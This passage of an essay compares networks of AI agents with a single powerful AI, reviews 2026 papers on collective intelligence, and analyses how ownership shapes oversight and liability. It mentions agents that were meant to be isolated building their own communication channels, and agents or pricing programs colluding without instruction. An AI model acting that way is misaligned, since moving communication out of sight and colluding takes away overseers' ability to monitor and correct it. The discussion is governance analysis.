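Tomašev and colleagues still think a network may be easier to govern than one powerful AI, because regulators can watch transactions between agents more easily than they can interpret a model's internal workings. That holds only if the agents use monitored channels. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another built their own channels.

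### An explosion made of many minds

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas offer a more optimistic version in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, March 2026). They think the idea of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. They expect intelligence to grow the way a city does, through billions of people interacting with an even larger number of AI agents.

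Their main evidence is historical. They describe earlier leaps in intelligence as new ways of combining minds. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew larger, language let people build on knowledge they hadn't discovered themselves, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan beyond any member's lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't need to understand the economy that the accounts made possible.

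The analogy is a good reason to take groups seriously, but it provides little evidence about how fast an intelligence explosion would be, since the earlier leaps took far longer than a few months. It also doesn't show who would own the agents, since a bureaucracy can serve a single ruler.

Evans and colleagues also rely on an experiment that two of them helped run. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems to several language models and used another AI to analyse their written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which its developer trained to reason at length, asked and answered its own questions much more often than an ordinary model built on the same base. It also changed viewpoint and reconciled conflicting ideas more often. These differences remained after the team controlled for the length of the reasoning.

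To test whether this conversational style improved answers, the researchers studied a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They found an internal signal linked to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" and changed its strength while the model solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. In one puzzle, the model had to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the signal raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and reversing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

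This is good evidence that something about the style helps on these puzzles. It's less clear that a debate between viewpoints is responsible, since strengthening the signal also made the model check its work much more often. The experiment also used only single models, and if one model can get some of the benefits of a group by arguing with itself, the result is weak evidence that general intelligence will be spread across many agents.

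Evans and colleagues think current methods for making AI safe resemble a parent correcting a child, which can't work for billions of agents. They would rely on institutions instead. A court works because judges, lawyers and juries have defined roles, whoever fills them. AI agents could have similar roles. For example, a labour department's AI could check a company's hiring software for discrimination. They conclude that "power must check power", and worry that policies designed for a single superintelligence would target something that may never exist. But the auditing agents would need independent owners, because managers can overrule an agent that belongs to the company it audits.

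### Copies and colleagues

Singer and Garzino Demo, philosophers at the University of Pennsylvania, make a related argument in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026). They think major discoveries will come from teams of AI agents that think differently from one another, because such teams try more ideas and are slower to settle on a wrong one. Some members can also take risks while others check the evidence.

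The evidence includes mathematical results, computer simulations of research communities and the history of science. For example, doctors once disagreed about whether stomach acid or bacteria caused most ulcers. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, and nearly everyone stopped looking for them. A few researchers kept looking and turned out to be right. None of this is a direct test of AI teams, but AI researchers could plausibly also give up too early on an idea that works.

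On this view, most current teams of AI agents aren't diverse enough. A model that criticises its own reasoning probably still has the knowledge gaps it had when it made the mistake, which limits how much the internal debates that Kim and colleagues found can help. Giving copies different instructions helps somewhat, but the deepest differences come from training models on different data or building them differently.

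A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If n agents estimate the same quantity and the correlation between their errors is ρ, averaging their answers is as good as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

fully independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a million copies of one model are worth two independent judges. Five models with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about 3.6. These correlations are invented, and the formula applies to judgements, not to work that agents can divide up. But it suggests why a firm with millions of AI researchers might still be poor at deciding which ideas to pursue.

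Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a mathematical argument that specialised agents learn more efficiently than one general model. Ignoring constant factors, they estimate the agents' error relative to the general model's as

$$K\,N^{\frac1D-\frac1d},$$

where K is the number of kinds of task and N the number of training examples. D measures the complexity of all the tasks together, and d that of the hardest single task. With K at 10, D at 20 and d at 5, the agents have about 26% more error with a million examples and 84% less with a trillion. The result assumes that the tasks split up perfectly and that the system almost always picks the right agent. The comparison is also with a general model that can't exploit the structure of its tasks, which real models seem to do quite well. It therefore says little about whether a network of agents would beat a frontier model in practice.

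### Many agents, one owner

These arguments are about how an AI system is organised, and leave open who owns it. Every combination has an example:

| | One AI system | Many agents |
|---|---|---|
| **One owner** | Goetz's Google-sized AI | The agents doing research at OpenAI or Anthropic |
| **Many owners** | Covenant-72B during training, on chips from up to 20 participants | A patchwork AGI on an open market |

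The frontier companies are moving towards using many AI agents inside a single firm. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecasts that each leading American company's workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI agents. This is close to Drexler's picture of many systems sharing the research, except that one company owns them all. A better orchestrator could cause a sudden jump in capability inside that company, just as it could on an open market, and the company could keep the orchestrator to itself.

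A single owner can also run a large team of agents more efficiently. According to *Lossy self-improvement*, adding agents and compute to a problem leads to more loss and repetition, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. A company can reduce the repetition by sharing records among all its agents, while competitors are unlikely to share records with each other.

Different people can own the agents, the model behind them and the chips they run on. Suppose a thousand businesses each own agents that use one company's closed model. That company could switch off every agent at once, and a bad update could make them all fail together. If the businesses ran an open-weight model on their own machines instead, nobody could switch off all the agents at once.

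### Which dangers come from where

One way to separate the dangers is to keep the agents the same and change who owns them. If one company owns a thousand research agents, its managers can stop them all with one order and read all their logs. They can also hide the work from everyone else, or use the results to gain power over other people. If the agents belong to a thousand companies, no single manager can do any of these things with all of them. Racing and headroom also depend on ownership, regardless of whether each owner runs one system or a million agents.

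Other dangers come from having many agents, whether one company owns them all or many companies do. A thousand agents together may have abilities that no test of a single agent would reveal. One agent's mistake can set off a chain of reactions faster than people can intervene. Agents can also collude without being told to. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high by watching the market, without communicating. A company that replaced its agents with one very capable system would avoid most of these problems, but it would have fewer messages to inspect and no independent agents to check one another's work.

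When one company's agents cause harm together, a court can hold the company liable without working out which agent was at fault, much as it does with employees. If the agents belong to a thousand businesses, each business can plausibly say that its own agent did nothing wrong. Requiring every agent to carry its owner's identity would help investigators find all the businesses involved. But investigators would still have to work out which of thousands of ordinary-looking transactions caused the harm, and an agent running on an open-weight model outside the market might not have an identity to trace.
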